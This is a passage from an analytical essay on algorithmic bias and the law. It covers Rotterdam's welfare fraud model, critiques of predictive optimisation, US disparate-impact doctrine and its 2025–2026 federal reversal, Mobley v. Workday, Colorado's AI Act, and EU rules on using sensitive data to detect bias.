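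How much software contributed is less certain. Wang and colleagues blame an algorithm, but Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, describes a machine-learning model as one of several methods for selecting parents and says the extent of its role is unclear. Critics, including the Dutch data protection authority, objected that the model used income and whether a claimant was a Dutch national.

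More is known about Rotterdam, because the city gave Lighthouse Reports its model and code. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, which used 315 inputs, including age, sex, children, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Investigators reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes during home visits. Some recipients lost benefits or had to repay large sums because of small errors.

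The reporters ran the model on its training data, which the city had disclosed by accident. They compared people who differed in some respect, and also changed a trait in everyone's file and scored the files again:

| Comparison | How much likelier to be flagged |
|---|---|
| People with money problems and people without | More than 2 times |
| The same files with poor Dutch and with good Dutch | About 2.2 times |
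| The same files as migrant mothers and as single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

The first comparison does not isolate the effect of poverty, because people with money problems may differ from others in more than their finances. The reporters also could not check whether people with high scores broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the results of past investigations. But the training data were clearly poor. They included only 52 people under 27, or 0.4% of the total, though this group made up about 7% of recipients and age influenced the score more than any other input.

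The model was not very accurate either. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks found some breach, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases, so the model would have found a breach in roughly 32%. About two-thirds of the people investigated would have done nothing wrong.

Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, point out that almost none of the inputs had a direct causal link to fraud. The inputs left out how much money people had received and whether they met the conditions for it, but included how long a medical reason had excused them from applying for jobs. The researchers trace the suspicion of migrant mothers to Dutch welfare policies that are decades older than the software. They argue that the city could have noticed the problem before launch by comparing the inputs with that history.

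### The people outside the comparison

Suppose Rotterdam had corrected all this, so that its model flagged men and women, and migrants and non-migrants, at the same rate. The model would still have scored only people on welfare. Imagine a poor district where half the residents claim welfare and a rich one where one in a hundred does. If the city investigates one claimant in 30 everywhere, a resident of the poor district has a 1 in 60 chance of being investigated, compared with 1 in 3,000 in the rich district. An auditor who compares only claimants will find that those in both districts are investigated at the same rate.

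Only claimants can commit welfare fraud, as the city could reply, so a better comparison is with richer people who also owe the state accurate information. If the tax office sends a polite letter about an undeclared savings account while the welfare office counts toothbrushes, poor people are treated more harshly for the same kind of mistake. Nobody can discover this from the welfare model's data, which don't include those taxpayers. The data also omit people who never apply. According to van Schie and colleagues, distrust of the Dutch system deters people from claiming money they are entitled to, especially those who need it most.

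*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) gives an example from hiring of a problem that bias audits miss. Employers use automated video interviews and personality games mostly to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build such tools. A bias audit compares the people who took the test with each other, so it can't show that poorer workers are the ones who have to take it. Narayanan considers these tests demeaning and doubts that they work. One video tool gave a candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

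### Where the law protects social status

The EU Charter's ban on discrimination by social origin, property and birth binds only EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. The EU directives that bind private employers cover sex, race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not class. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also leaves out class. India's constitution forbids the state to discriminate by caste. American federal statutes do not mention caste, although Seattle outlawed caste discrimination in 2023.

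Rotterdam shows the effect of such gaps. Lighthouse Reports lists race, gender, nationality, sexual orientation and marital status among the grounds protected by the Dutch General Equal Treatment Act. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk by their language is indirect discrimination by origin, so a recipient could object to the inputs about her command of Dutch. Poverty is not on the list, so she would have a much weaker case against the input that recorded how many days she had been short of money.

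The reason for the omission is that a law against every disadvantage linked to income would stop banks from checking whether borrowers can repay and shops from charging prices. Discrimination by caste or birth is easier to ban, since nobody chooses these and they have no bearing on whether someone can do a job. For class, a law could ban the use of accents or parents' occupations, and require organisations to justify any rule that mainly disadvantages the poor. That requirement would have applied to Rotterdam's model, which would have been hard to justify because its accuracy was weak.

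### The case for not building a system

Wang and colleagues argue that systems for *predictive optimisation* should not exist unless their makers can justify them. These systems use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. Wang and colleagues ask readers to imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score. Wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so teenagers from rich districts get licences and poorer teenagers don't. Families who can afford it move house to improve their child's score. Teenagers who are refused a licence cannot find out why, so they cannot appeal effectively.

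The team reviewed 387 documents, found 47 possible real cases and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS and the hospital software. They tested each against seven objections. Some are familiar, such as a poorly chosen target or training data from the wrong population. Others concern prediction itself:

- A forecast does not show what to do. A court that predicts a missed hearing can jail the defendant or help him get there.
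- Social outcomes are hard to predict with any method.
- Proper appeals need human staff, which cancels much of the saving from automation.
- People change their behaviour to please the system, and those who know how it works gain the most.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in every case, though much of it was partial or circumstantial, partly because developers were secretive, they say. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate" and that developers should have to prove otherwise. They would hold public bodies to a higher standard than private firms, and would also raise the standard where people have no alternative, the stakes are high, or the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. All four conditions apply to Rotterdam's model, although it fits their definition only loosely because the city wanted to know who was already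 breaking the rules.

Green's objection would apply even to a tool that worked perfectly. Wang and colleagues argue instead that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency developers promise. The researchers deliberately leave out calls to overhaul a whole institution, because an official in charge of one programme can dismiss those as somebody else's job. Their argument is therefore easier to act on, but it weakens as prediction improves.

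### Replies to the structural critics

Without software, people make the decisions, and they are biased too. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and arbitrary. Narayanan cites a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and others, in which an algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Racial disparities also fell. A reduction in jailing that large would greatly benefit poor defendants, and critics who want to wait for deeper reform should explain why these defendants must wait too. But the simulation assumes that judges follow the scores. When Kentucky introduced risk scores, White defendants benefited more than Black ones, because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in mixed urban areas.

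The simulation also assumes that courts should jail people for what they might do. In work that Narayanan describes, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. Respondents thought even short jail stays were so harmful that Stevenson and Mayson concluded no existing tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention.

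Refusing to use a system can also hurt the people the refusal is meant to protect. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* gives the example of screening for diabetic eye disease. Human graders catch 90% of serious cases, while software catches 97% in a disadvantaged ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. The group's share of referrals falls slightly, from 7.3% to 7.1%, so by that measure the software makes inequality worse. But a hospital that rejected the software would miss seven more of every hundred serious cases in that group. This argument is strong for tools that provide a benefit, but much weaker for fraud detection, which burdens the people it flags and where the city can check a random sample instead, as Rotterdam also did.

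Finally, a system can be corrected once its bias has been measured. A caseworker could not have rescored thousands of Rotterdam files, with one trait changed at a time, and given consistent answers. Narayanan cites British police who changed a risk tool because it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods, but he adds that such successes are few and needed public pressure. Rotterdam had written code to test its model for bias but never used it, and Lighthouse Reports needed nearly two years to get access. The city changed the inputs four times and still could not remove the bias, so it stopped using the model.

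Many critics go further and claim that such corrections do harm, because they make a bad institution look acceptable and delay its reform. Narayanan calls bias audits "a bandage for a bandage", but he admits that this claim is hard to test.

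## Whether an unequal outcome is unlawful when nobody intended it

The four views lead to different answers on five practical questions. The first is whether an unequal outcome breaks the law when nobody intended it. The others are whether a system may use data on race and gender to find and correct bias, whether less discrimination means less accuracy, whether anyone can make a language model ignore who a person is, and whether corrections and audits work once a system is in use. The first question affects the others because its answer determines which corrections a company must consider and which could get it sued.

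### Griggs and the three steps

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required workers to have finished high school or passed a general intelligence test to get certain jobs. Both requirements kept out Black workers far more often than White ones, and neither had much to do with doing the job well. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The Court held that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

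Congress wrote this rule into Title VII in 1991, partly in response to a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery. The cannery's workers had relied only on the fact that most people in the worst jobs were not White. In 1989 the Supreme Court required them to identify the specific practice that caused the imbalance, and Congress kept that requirement. The Court had also required workers to prove that the employer's justification failed, but Congress instead required the employer to prove its justification.

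*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, applies the resulting three-step test to hiring software. Suppose a warehouse chain's software marks applicants down for living far from the warehouses, as most Black applicants in the region do.

1. The applicants must show that this particular practice causes a significant gap between groups. They might show that 30% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants pass the screening, and that the gap closes when the software ignores distance.
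2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It might produce records showing that workers with long journeys are late more often.
3. The applicants can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer as well with a smaller gap, if the employer refuses to adopt it. The chain could ask people whether they can reliably arrive by six in the morning.

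Machine learning makes the first step difficult, because a model may combine hundreds of inputs and no single one may explain the gap. Under the 1991 statute, if applicants can show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

This test doesn't require equal results. An employer with a good enough reason can keep a practice that excludes far more women than men, as long as nobody finds an equally good alternative. But an employer can fail the test even if its software never received data on race or sex, which may be true of the warehouse software.

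### The four-fifths rule

Four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978 to help employers apply this law. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, a rough test for whether a gap is large enough to need explaining. The employer divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest rate. In the warehouse example:

30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

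This ratio is below 0.8, so federal agencies would generally treat it as evidence of a disparate impact. The employer has not necessarily broken the law, because it may be able to justify the practice.

The rule is easy to apply, but it ignores the number of applicants, so it can flag gaps that arose by chance and miss gaps that probably didn't. If ten men and ten women apply and eight of them are chosen by lot, the two groups' totals will differ by at least two about 65% of the time. Three successes against five are therefore almost no evidence of bias, though the ratio is again 0.6. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, pass rates of 50% and 48% give a ratio of 0.96, which is well above the rule's threshold, yet a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 200 times. The guidelines therefore allow agencies to disregard large gaps in small samples and to act on smaller gaps that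 are both statistically and practically significant.

The result also depends on whether one compares pass rates or rejection rates. If 90% of one group and 75% of another pass, the ratio is 0.83 and the employer satisfies the rule. But the software rejects 10% of the first group and 25% of the second, so members of the second group are two and a half times as likely to be turned away. An engineer who defines fairness in a program as a pass-rate ratio above 0.8 will miss this difference in rejection rates.

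An employer whose practice has a disparate impact is supposed to *validate* it, and the guidelines allow three ways to do so. The employer can use data to show that people who score higher do the job better. It can also show that the test is a sample of the work, such as typing for a typist, or that the test measures a trait that matters for the job. A model that has learned only which applicants past recruiters liked does not obviously meet any of these standards, because the recruiters' choices are not evidence of who works well.

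### How European law differs

EU directives allow a rule that would otherwise count as indirect discrimination if the organisation using it can show that the rule has a legitimate aim and that the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. In 2015 the European Court of Justice applied this test to a Bulgarian electricity company. In a mostly Roma district, the company hung its meters six or seven metres up, too high for residents to read, while elsewhere it hung them less than two metres up. It said people in the district tampered with the meters. The Court thought the practice might be direct discrimination. If it was indirect, the company would have to show that no less harmful measure would stop the tampering, and that the harm to residents was not out of proportion to the benefit.

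That last requirement has no clear counterpart in Title VII. An American employer wins if its practice is job-related and there is no equally good alternative, however heavily the practice burdens one group. A European court can still find such a burden excessive.

The larger difference for software is in how the law treats less harmful alternatives. In the United States, applicants must identify one, though they usually have neither the model nor its data. In Europe, the organisation must show that its rule is necessary, which is hard to do if it has never looked for a less harmful one. European claimants also don't have to show a particular ratio between groups' outcomes, and they can sometimes rely on common knowledge about a rule's likely effects, because the directives cover a rule that *would* disadvantage a group.

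European law on race also covers housing, education, healthcare and services such as banking, which Title VII does not, though the United States has separate statutes for some of these. But European protection against discrimination by age, religion, disability and sexual orientation applies only to employment.

### The federal government changes sides

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then planned to close by the end of that September almost all pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under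 Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes.

The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, gave the legal reasoning on 9 June 2026 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional.

The opinion starts from the premise that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal results. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a neutral law is not invalid merely because it burdens one race more than another. But an employer that may be held liable for unequal results has a reason to make them equal by taking race into account. The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, feared a disparate-impact claim, so it threw out a promotion exam on which White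 candidates had done better, denying promotions to people who had earned them. The opinion concludes that the government may not push employers to discriminate by race, because it may not do so itself.

The Office of Legal Counsel therefore keeps disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent. An unequal result should lead to liability when it strongly suggests that someone meant to discriminate. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court had just read a section of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. The opinion turns this into three limits on Title VII:

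- A practice needs only a rational connection with a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high-school diplomas count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
- Workers must prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and must allege facts that make this plausible when they first file the case.
- Workers must prove that an alternative would be equally effective, including in cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement stands.

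Under these limits the warehouse chain would almost certainly win. A preference for people who live nearby is rational, and the chain could argue that asking applicants about their commute is less reliable. The opinion also rejects the guidelines' rules on validation, which list 19 to 34 "essential" items for an employer to document, depending on the method.

### Whether the opinion is right

The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) gives the fullest reply. It points out that the law has never punished a disparity alone, because an employer can always defend a practice that predicts who will do the job well. Duke Power could have complied with *Griggs* without a racial quota by dropping its diploma requirement, which would also have helped White workers who had left school early.

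The Office of Legal Counsel anticipates part of this reply. It describes the EEOC's approach as a *qualified* demand for racial proportionality, and argues that validation is so costly and uncertain that employers will prefer to adjust their numbers. That is a factual claim, but the opinion relies on court cases and legal scholarship and does not measure how often employers respond to legal risk with quotas and how often they drop a pointless requirement. New Haven is also an awkward example because the city lost. The Supreme Court held that an employer may not discard results because of race without strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable, so Title VII already restrains the reaction that worries the government. The Office maintains that the pressure exists all the same.

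The critics' strongest argument is the text of the statute. The 1991 provision refers to a practice that "causes a disparate impact" and does not mention intent. Congress also made the employer prove its justification, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption that ordinary tests are job-related. The National Women's Law Center adds that *Callais* was about voting, which involves a different statute and constitutional amendment. The Office of Legal Counsel also has to explain why the Supreme Court found liability in *Griggs* after lower courts had found no intent. It says that the facts pointed to intent anyway, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. That account is plausible, but the Court gave a different reason for its decision.

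The opinion also treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. Yet under the third step of the statutory test, an employer is liable for refusing an equally good alternative with a smaller racial gap. A firm that retrains its AI model to reduce the gap may therefore be committing intentional discrimination, according to the opinion, by making a change that the statute could require.

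Still, the constitutional worry predates the present government. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise "serious constitutional questions". In *Ricci* it declined to decide whether disparate impact is compatible with equal protection. The critics have the better reading of Title VII as it stands, but it is unclear what today's Supreme Court would do with the statute.

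If the opinion's reading prevailed, most bias in software would be lawful, because its most common causes, such as a badly chosen target or faulty labels, involve no intent to exclude anybody. Applicants could still win if a firm learned of a gap, received an equally good model without it and refused to switch, since the refusal would look deliberate. The search for less discriminatory algorithms would therefore matter more to applicants, but it might appeal less to firms that prefer not to know about a gap.

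### Whom the opinion binds

According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026), the opinion binds all federal agencies. But Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* notes that it has no force in litigation, where *Griggs* and the 1991 statute still apply. Workers can therefore bring their own disparate-impact claims, and states can enforce their own laws. However, workers lose the help of a public investigator. Crowell & Moring expect the EEOC to respond to such complaints by immediately issuing the letter that allows a worker to sue. This loss is serious when software makes the decision, because a rejected applicant may not know that a program scored them.

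Federal agencies have since acted on the opinion. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective 6 July 2026, so employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on them in good faith. Later in July the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to report the make-up of their workforces. NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* reports that the federal personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own rules on 31 July but still requires job-related selection.

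The Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, may soon be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the EEOC had sent a rescission plan to the White House for review. The government's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. The National Law Review says the change would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. Employers and courts could also still use the four-fifths calculation, since Title VII never depended on it.

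No court appears to have ruled on the opinion's reasoning yet. A contributor to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), who welcomes the opinion, expects the EEOC to sue firms that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate-impact claims. The firms would cite Title VII's disparate-impact provisions in their defense, and a judge would then have to decide whether those provisions are constitutional.

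Labour economists quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) said that fewer new clients had asked in recent years for broad audits of pay, promotion and background checks. They advise firms to keep doing these audits, because a company that faces a private lawsuit will need the data to defend itself. One lawyer said that courts are unlikely to hear disputes about today's decisions until after Trump's term, when federal policy may have changed again.

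### Mobley v. Workday

In the leading American case on hiring software, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said that employers using its platform had turned him down for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes of his application. Workday replied that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 the court held that a software vendor can be liable as the employers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) describes this ruling as the critical one. Without it, applicants might have had to sue hundreds of employers one by one.

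In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard for this step was low. Workday then argued that the federal law on age discrimination gives job applicants, as opposed to employees, no disparate-impact claim. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had taken that position. The judge rejected Workday's argument in March 2026, and on 6 July she refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to the case history in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Justice Department's opinion excludes age claims like these because the Constitution restricts distinctions by age far less than distinctions by race.

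On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin also allowed the claims under California law to proceed, because Workday had allegedly run the screening from its California headquarters. She let the applicants argue that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains that she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants only because the plaintiff had added it without permission.

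None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. Workday disputes the evidence that it does in its latest filings, of 10 November 2026, which Bot Mutiny summarises in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday says that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications. It also argues that there is no single practice to challenge, because two companies built the three features and each customer decides whether to switch them on. It adds that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

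The comparison of employers is weak evidence because most job applications are rejected, whichever employer receives them. A list of rejections from both kinds of employer therefore can't show whether the software changed anyone's chances. Comparing the pass rates of older and younger applicants would be far more informative, but Workday says that the data the applicants obtained do not include age and that their expert did not analyse it. The court will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

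The applicants also lost a ruling over Workday's bias-testing data. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to make sure they do not harm protected groups, but on 1 June 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data and the company need not hand them over. A company can therefore test its software under its lawyers' supervision, correct what it finds and withhold the results from the people the software may have harmed. The ruling encourages companies to test, since they need not fear that the results will be used against them, but it makes the first step of a lawsuit harder.

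### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first of its kind in an American state, was meant to prevent discrimination before anyone had to sue. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take care to avoid *algorithmic discrimination*, and users to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact. Businesses complained of the burden, and the legislature postponed the law. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming that the law violated free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department asked to join the case. On 14 May the governor signed SB 26-189, which repeals those duties.

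Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes what replaces them from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, loans, insurance, healthcare and public services. Organisations must tell people beforehand that they use it. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can correct false data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and must examine the underlying evidence instead of deferring to the software.

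These rights would have helped the Dutch parents whom officials accused of fraud using data the parents could not correct. They are much less useful against bias that appears only across thousands of cases. A rejected applicant at the warehouse chain could check that her address was right and have someone reconsider her application, but she has no right to correct the score itself, and she would not learn that the software passes 30% of Black applicants and 50% of White ones.

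The exemptions are wide as well. Davis Wright Tremaine note that the law largely exempts healthcare organisations covered by federal privacy rules, and excludes certain uses for preventing fraud. The hospital software of 2019 and a model like Rotterdam's would therefore probably be exempt from most of it. EPIC, a civil-liberties group that opposed the repeal, also objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties. However, people can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws, and SB 26-189 requires courts to divide liability between developer and user according to fault. It also voids contracts in which either shifts its own liability for discrimination to the other.

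### The EU's duty to examine data

The EU has kept the kind of preventive duty that Colorado gave up, but has postponed it. Article 10 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must then take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Suppliers must also state what they assume the data measure. Under that requirement, the makers of the hospital software would have had to state the assumption behind their central mistake, that the cost of care measures illness.

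The July 2026 amendment moved the start date for this duty to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The equality directives apply in the meantime, so a European employer whose software disadvantages women may already have to justify it.

Article 10 does not specify a fairness metric or an acceptable gap between groups. As under the equality directives, a supplier can therefore report whichever measure makes its system look fairest, and a regulator would have to argue that the supplier chose the wrong comparison.

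### What the law encourages designers to do

The legal orders reward different mechanisms, and some discourage a correction that engineers recommend:

| | Requires | Rewards | Forbids or discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII in the courts | A justification for any practice that causes a significant gap | Measuring selection rates, validating scores and looking for alternatives | Separate cut-offs or adjusted test scores by race or sex |
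| US federal policy since 2025 | Equal treatment of individuals | Leaving race and sex out of decisions | Changing a practice in order to alter the racial balance |
| Colorado from 2027 | Notice, explanation, correction of data and human review | Clear instructions from developers, since courts divide liability by fault | Contracts that shift liability for discrimination |
| EU law | A justification for indirect discrimination; from December 2027, an examination of data for bias | Evidence that no less harmful model would do | Automatic preference for one group |

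The 1991 statute that secured disparate-impact claims also bans separate cut-offs, so American employers cannot use the separate thresholds of Hardt, Price and Srebro in hiring tests. European law leaves a little more room. In 1997 the European Court of Justice allowed a rule that preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were scarce, provided that someone considered each man's circumstances individually. A program that adds points to every woman's score would not meet that condition.

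Neither Title VII nor the EU directives require employers to audit their software regularly, though New York City does. Under Title VII, a firm that audits its software may find a gap that it then has to justify. Not auditing leaves the firm with less to disclose, but also with less evidence to defend itself. Either way, the firm faces the same practical difficulty as the applicants in *Mobley*, because comparing groups requires data on who belongs to them.

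## Whether a system may use data on race and gender to find and correct bias

A bank that wants to know whether its credit software rejects Roma applicants more often than others has to know which applicants are Roma. Banks usually don't have this information, and European privacy law makes it hard to collect. If the bank gets the data and finds a gap, equality law may forbid the most direct way of closing it.

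The bank could use data on ethnicity in three ways. It could *measure* the gap by comparing approval rates after the software has made its decisions. It could *train* a model with the data, for instance by reweighing past cases, and then run the finished model without knowing anyone's ethnicity. Or it could *apply different rules* to individuals, such as a lower cut-off for Roma applicants, which would require knowing each applicant's ethnicity when it decides.

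Privacy law restricts all three uses because each requires the data. Equality law rarely restricts measurement, which doesn't change decisions about anyone, and is strictest about applying different rules to individuals based on race or gender. Training falls in between because it changes who gets a loan, but the finished model gives two applicants with the same file the same answer.

### What the GDPR forbids

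Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, and data on health and sexual orientation. The ban is partly meant to prevent discrimination, since an organisation can't misuse data it doesn't have.

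Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of special categories of data (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius 2025, *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*). An employer can therefore record applicants' sex under the ordinary rules, which still require a lawful reason. Income and parents' occupation are not on the list either, so privacy law restricts measuring bias by class less than measuring bias by race.

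The ban in Article 9 covers data that *reveal* ethnicity, so van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that an employer may not infer ethnicity from other information either.

One exception is explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and a job applicant may fear that refusing will count against her. Those who agree may also differ from those who refuse, which would distort the measurement. Another exception covers substantial public interest, but it must be based on EU or national law. Some equality lawyers think the GDPR already left enough room to test for discrimination, but Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that in most circumstances it did not. Their reading seems better, at least for private firms. When the EU first drafted its AI Act, no EU law made an exception for detecting bias, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) observed.

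### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Article 10(5) of the AI Act created that exception, but only for suppliers of high-risk systems. A bank that bought its credit software could not rely on the exception, and neither could the maker of a system outside the high-risk list. *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination provisions* (2025) notes that Article 10(5) gave suppliers a right, a point people often overlook when they discuss the Act's burdens.

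The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a wider permission in a new Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Suppliers of high-risk systems can therefore already use such data to prepare for duties that begin in December 2027 or later.

| Who may process the data | To find and correct which biases | Does the AI Act require them to look? |
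|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of high-risk systems | Those that Article 10 tells them to look for | Yes, once the postponed duties apply |
| Organisations that use high-risk systems | Those likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination | Article 4a creates no such duty |
| Suppliers and users of other AI systems and models | The same | Article 4a creates no such duty |

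In every case the processing must be "strictly necessary". If 5,000 applicants are enough to reveal a gap, the bank would struggle to justify recording the ethnicity of 500,000. It must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The bank limits re-use by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
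- Only authorised people, bound to confidentiality, have access, and the bank documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The bank deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The bank's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the same conditions into questions for makers of hiring software, such as whether their logs record every access to the data. A firm that later used the data for marketing would break both the AI Act and the GDPR, according to *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024).

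The duty to delete suits a single test better than continuous monitoring. Bias can return when the bank retrains its model or attracts different customers, and the bank may then have to collect the data again. Separate cut-offs fit the article worst, because the bank would need every applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the software. Article 4a lifts only a ban in privacy law, so a correction that amounts to direct discrimination is still unlawful even if the bank was allowed to hold the data.

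### Whether the exception goes too far

The EU's data protection authorities commented on the European Commission's draft in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). The EDPB brings together the national authorities, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions. They supported a wider exception in principle, because uncorrected bias may harm more people than the processing does. But they wanted to restore the requirement that the processing be "strictly" necessary, which the draft had weakened to "necessary" or, outside the duties on high-risk suppliers, "necessary and proportionate". They also asked for examples of lower-risk systems that would justify using such sensitive data, and for clarity on whether firms must look for bias.

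The authorities got most of what they asked for. The final text requires strict necessity throughout, which the European Parliament had also demanded in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The preamble gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits, and under Article 4a the wider permission creates no duty. The authorities were less successful in asking to limit the exception, outside high-risk systems, to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious". The test in the regulation is whether a bias is *likely* to harm fundamental rights, with no separate threshold for how serious the harm must be.

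A more basic objection is that the data are themselves dangerous. In slides presented at the French data protection authority, CNIL (2023), van Bekkum listed leaks, unforeseen new uses and the chilling effect of being asked, and concluded that no perfect safeguards exist. The Netherlands has particular reason for caution because its population register recorded religion and helped the German occupiers find Jews. Article 4a also lets a firm that has no duty to look for bias collect data on ethnicity, find a gap and not disclose it, provided the firm can show that the processing was strictly necessary.

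But without such data, some discrimination stays hidden. A Dutch education agency selected people using their age, education and distance (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR*). Together these could act as proxies for ethnicity, and nobody can test for that without knowing some people's ethnicity. The case for the exception is stronger than the case against it for decisions as serious as a loan, a job or an accusation of fraud. It is weaker for trivial uses, and IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* argues that lawmakers did not mean to cover every possible bias. The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines that will discuss bias detection, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

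### Different cut-offs for different groups

A separate cut-off for each group makes a person's result depend on their group. In Europe this is direct discrimination, which is lawful only in narrow circumstances, such as casting a dark-skinned actor as Othello. Accurate statistics about a group do not justify it. In 2011 the European Court of Justice struck down a rule that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data.

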